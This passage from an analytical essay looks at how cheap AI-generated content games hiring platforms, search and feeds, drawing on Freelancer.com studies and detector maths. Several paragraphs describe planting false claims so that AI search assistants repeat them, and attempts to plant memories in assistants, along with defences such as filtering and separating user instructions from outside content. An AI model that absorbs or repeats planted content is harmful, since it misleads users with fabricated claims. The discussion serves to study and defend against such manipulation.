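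Google's John Mueller advises against cheap, quick tactics for getting into AI answers because Google's systems will eventually catch up with them (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). As with search spam, his warning is unlikely to deter someone who pays a dollar for a post and needs it to work for only a week.

### What happened to cover letters

A cover letter tailored to the job used to show that the applicant had read the advertisement and put some effort into the reply. The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains why employers could learn from this. If tailoring a letter is easier for able people, they will do more of it, and employers can use the letters to identify them even if the letters have no other use. This stops working once everyone can produce a tailored letter without effort.

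Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short proposal and a price. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the particular job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. The average price was about $149. By spring and summer 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. Scores had also become more spread out by then, so the value of a single point fell by a larger percentage, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

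AI also changed how proposals' scores related to the effort spent on them. Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write tended to score higher. In 2024, this was still true of proposals written without Freelancer.com's own AI tool, but among those written with it, the ones that took longer scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert used a model of the pre-ChatGPT market to simulate hiring if employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to judge by. Employers were less than 1% better off, because the lower prices made up for the weaker workers. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight.

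In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com's April 2023 launch of an AI tool for writing cover letters, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. By comparing members with and without access, they estimate that using the tool made a letter 1.31 standard deviations more tailored to the job. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. It fell in the first month, even for letters written without the tool, and it fell most among employers who had recently hired for similar work.

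People whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most from the tool. A capable applicant who learns a screening program's vocabulary can make its scores more accurate, but only while less capable applicants find that vocabulary harder to learn.

Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between replies and an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22%. Björkegren and colleagues' robust estimator would make the same shift, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, about a fifth of applications came from people who had not yet been hired through the site.

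Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or completed jobs. These results don't necessarily contradict the simulation, because the data end five months after the tool arrived, and only 17% of letters in that time came from it. Total hiring can also stay the same while different people get the jobs.

### Whether AI screeners favour AI-written text

The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so AI screening is an obvious response for employers.

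In the later period, their scoring model gave a proposal that took one minute about 11.2 points if the applicant had used the site's AI tool and 7.7 if not. An employer that ranked applicants this way would put AI users at the top, at a time when tailoring was a much weaker sign of ability than before. The AI-written proposals may really have been more tailored, so the gap doesn't show that the model was biased towards AI's style. To test for bias, researchers would need to show a screener the same facts in two versions, one written by a person and one by AI.

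The applicants a screener ranks highest might not be the best choices. Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing an AI draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer, equal to about two thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted applications. The editing may not have been the cause, since workers may have spent longer on applications for jobs that suited them better. But if editing helps people get hired and lowers their tailoring scores, a screener that rewards tailoring will penalise them for it. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2026 laboratory study by Cowgill and others, which found that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

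### Counting mass-produced content

Freelancer.com knows how many people use its AI tool because it records their clicks, but the 17% figure leaves out everyone who used ChatGPT instead. Most platforms have no such record, and outsiders have to judge the content itself. Kapwing did this when it counted AI-generated videos in a new YouTube account's feed, which may differ from other users' feeds.

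Automatic detectors can cover far more material but make more mistakes than a record of clicks. Cui and colleagues call current tools for detecting AI text error-prone and unreliable, citing tests that Weber-Wulff and colleagues published in 2023. If *p* is the true share of AI content, *t* the share of it that a detector catches and *f* the share of other content that it wrongly flags, then the detector flags

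*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

of everything it checks. Suppose 20% of posts are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 24% of all posts. If a new generation of AI models cuts the catch rate to 50%, the detector will flag 18%, and AI content will seem to be declining when its share hasn't changed. Anyone who estimates this share therefore has to keep testing the detector on text from the latest models.

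The share of AI content is also a poor guide to the amount of gaming. An honest freelancer who writes poor English may use AI to describe real experience. Google's rule therefore covers mass-produced pages that are meant mainly to manipulate rankings and do little for users, however people make them. YouTube's rules on repetitive videos work similarly.

Large volumes of AI text can mislead a system even when nobody is trying to game it. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for news and getting details of a Google update that had never happened. Its two sources were AI-written articles on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray suspects that the false claim began in one AI-written article, that automated sites copied it, and that the copies then looked like confirmation. If she is right, a seller who plants one false claim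 may get others to repeat it for free.

### What AI can do for the defence

AI can judge what a text says, which older ranking systems could do only crudely. Galdin and Silbert's model scored about 1.6 million proposals, far more than people could have read. On a small sample, its scores agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores agreed with each other. But the researchers could afford to score only 39% of the proposals sent after ChatGPT's release, while applicants could write one with a click.

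Judging content by its meaning should help more with videos and articles than with applications. A cover letter is only evidence of how well someone will do a job, so even a perfect reader can't recover information that the letter no longer contains. But a video is itself what the viewer wants, and a model that can follow it may detect that it holds back the answer until the last minute. X already uses AI to find posts that beg for engagement. Producers can respond by testing drafts on a similar model, but some of the resulting changes will be real improvements.

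AI can also check claims before repeating them. When Ray questioned a model further about the invented Google update, it seemed able to work out that the update had never happened. The assistant could have run that check before answering, though the answer would have been slower and more expensive. Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, other safeguards such as giving less weight to very new posts, limiting how much an answer relies on one site, and looking for similar posts that appear together. Limiting reliance on one site could spoil answers to specialised questions that only a few sites cover well, and giving less weight to new posts would hold back honest newcomers.

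The attempts to plant memories may be easier to stop. Many websites use the same ready-made tools and similar wording, so one filter can block many attempts. Microsoft says it also separates a user's instructions from outside content, which addresses the cause more directly. The planted claims in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be much harder to filter because they looked like ordinary articles.

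Users may gain the most from being able to say what they want. Someone who would enjoy one gossip video but not ten can now say so, and Instagram's interest lists show that a feed can respond to such requests. The operator still has to make sure the request came from the user.

### Comparing the costs

If a gamed post costs *C*, earns *V* when it gets through, and the operator stops a share *d* of such posts, people have reason to keep posting as long as

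(1 − *d*)*V* > *C*.

If a post costs *C* to make and earns *V* when it gets through, the operator has to stop at least 1 − *C*/*V* of posts to make gaming unprofitable. For a post that would earn $20, that means stopping 75% if posts cost $5 each, 95% if they cost $1, roughly what Liu and colleagues paid, and 99.5% if they cost 10 cents. When the cost falls to a tenth, the share of posts the operator can miss also falls to a tenth. Catching more with the same detector usually means flagging more honest people too.

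An operator can also charge for posting. Freelancer.com lets free members send 6 applications a month, while the cheapest plan that includes the AI tool costs $8.95 and allows 100, or about 9 cents each. Someone with only 6 applications has to choose jobs carefully even if AI writes the letters, so the employer can learn something from the decision to apply. Freelancer.com undermines this effect by selling a large allowance with the AI tool, but a stricter limit would hurt people who need to apply widely.

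The evidence so far suggests that gaming has the advantage with cover letters, and employers reacted by relying less on them. The evidence for AI assistants is more mixed. Planted claims about invented concepts spread easily, but claims about subjects with more existing coverage mostly failed, and some attempts to plant memories in assistants stopped working. None of these studies measured what both sides spent.

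Researchers could do so for AI search by repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment every few months with new, harmless inventions, and recording how much it costs to get a false detail into an answer. The first experiment took place before Google changed its rules in May. If the cost has since risen for Google but not for the other tools, the rule or its enforcement is probably working. The researchers should also publish accurate articles from new accounts, to see whether stronger defences block those too. They would need to include real products in crowded markets, with the makers' consent, because sellers have most to gain there.

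A hiring platform could randomly assign employers to see cover letters, no letters, or the results of a short paid task, then compare the cost per good hire. Applicants could use AI for the task too, but if it resembles the job closely enough, someone who can use AI to do it well can probably do the job the same way, and many employers would be happy with that.
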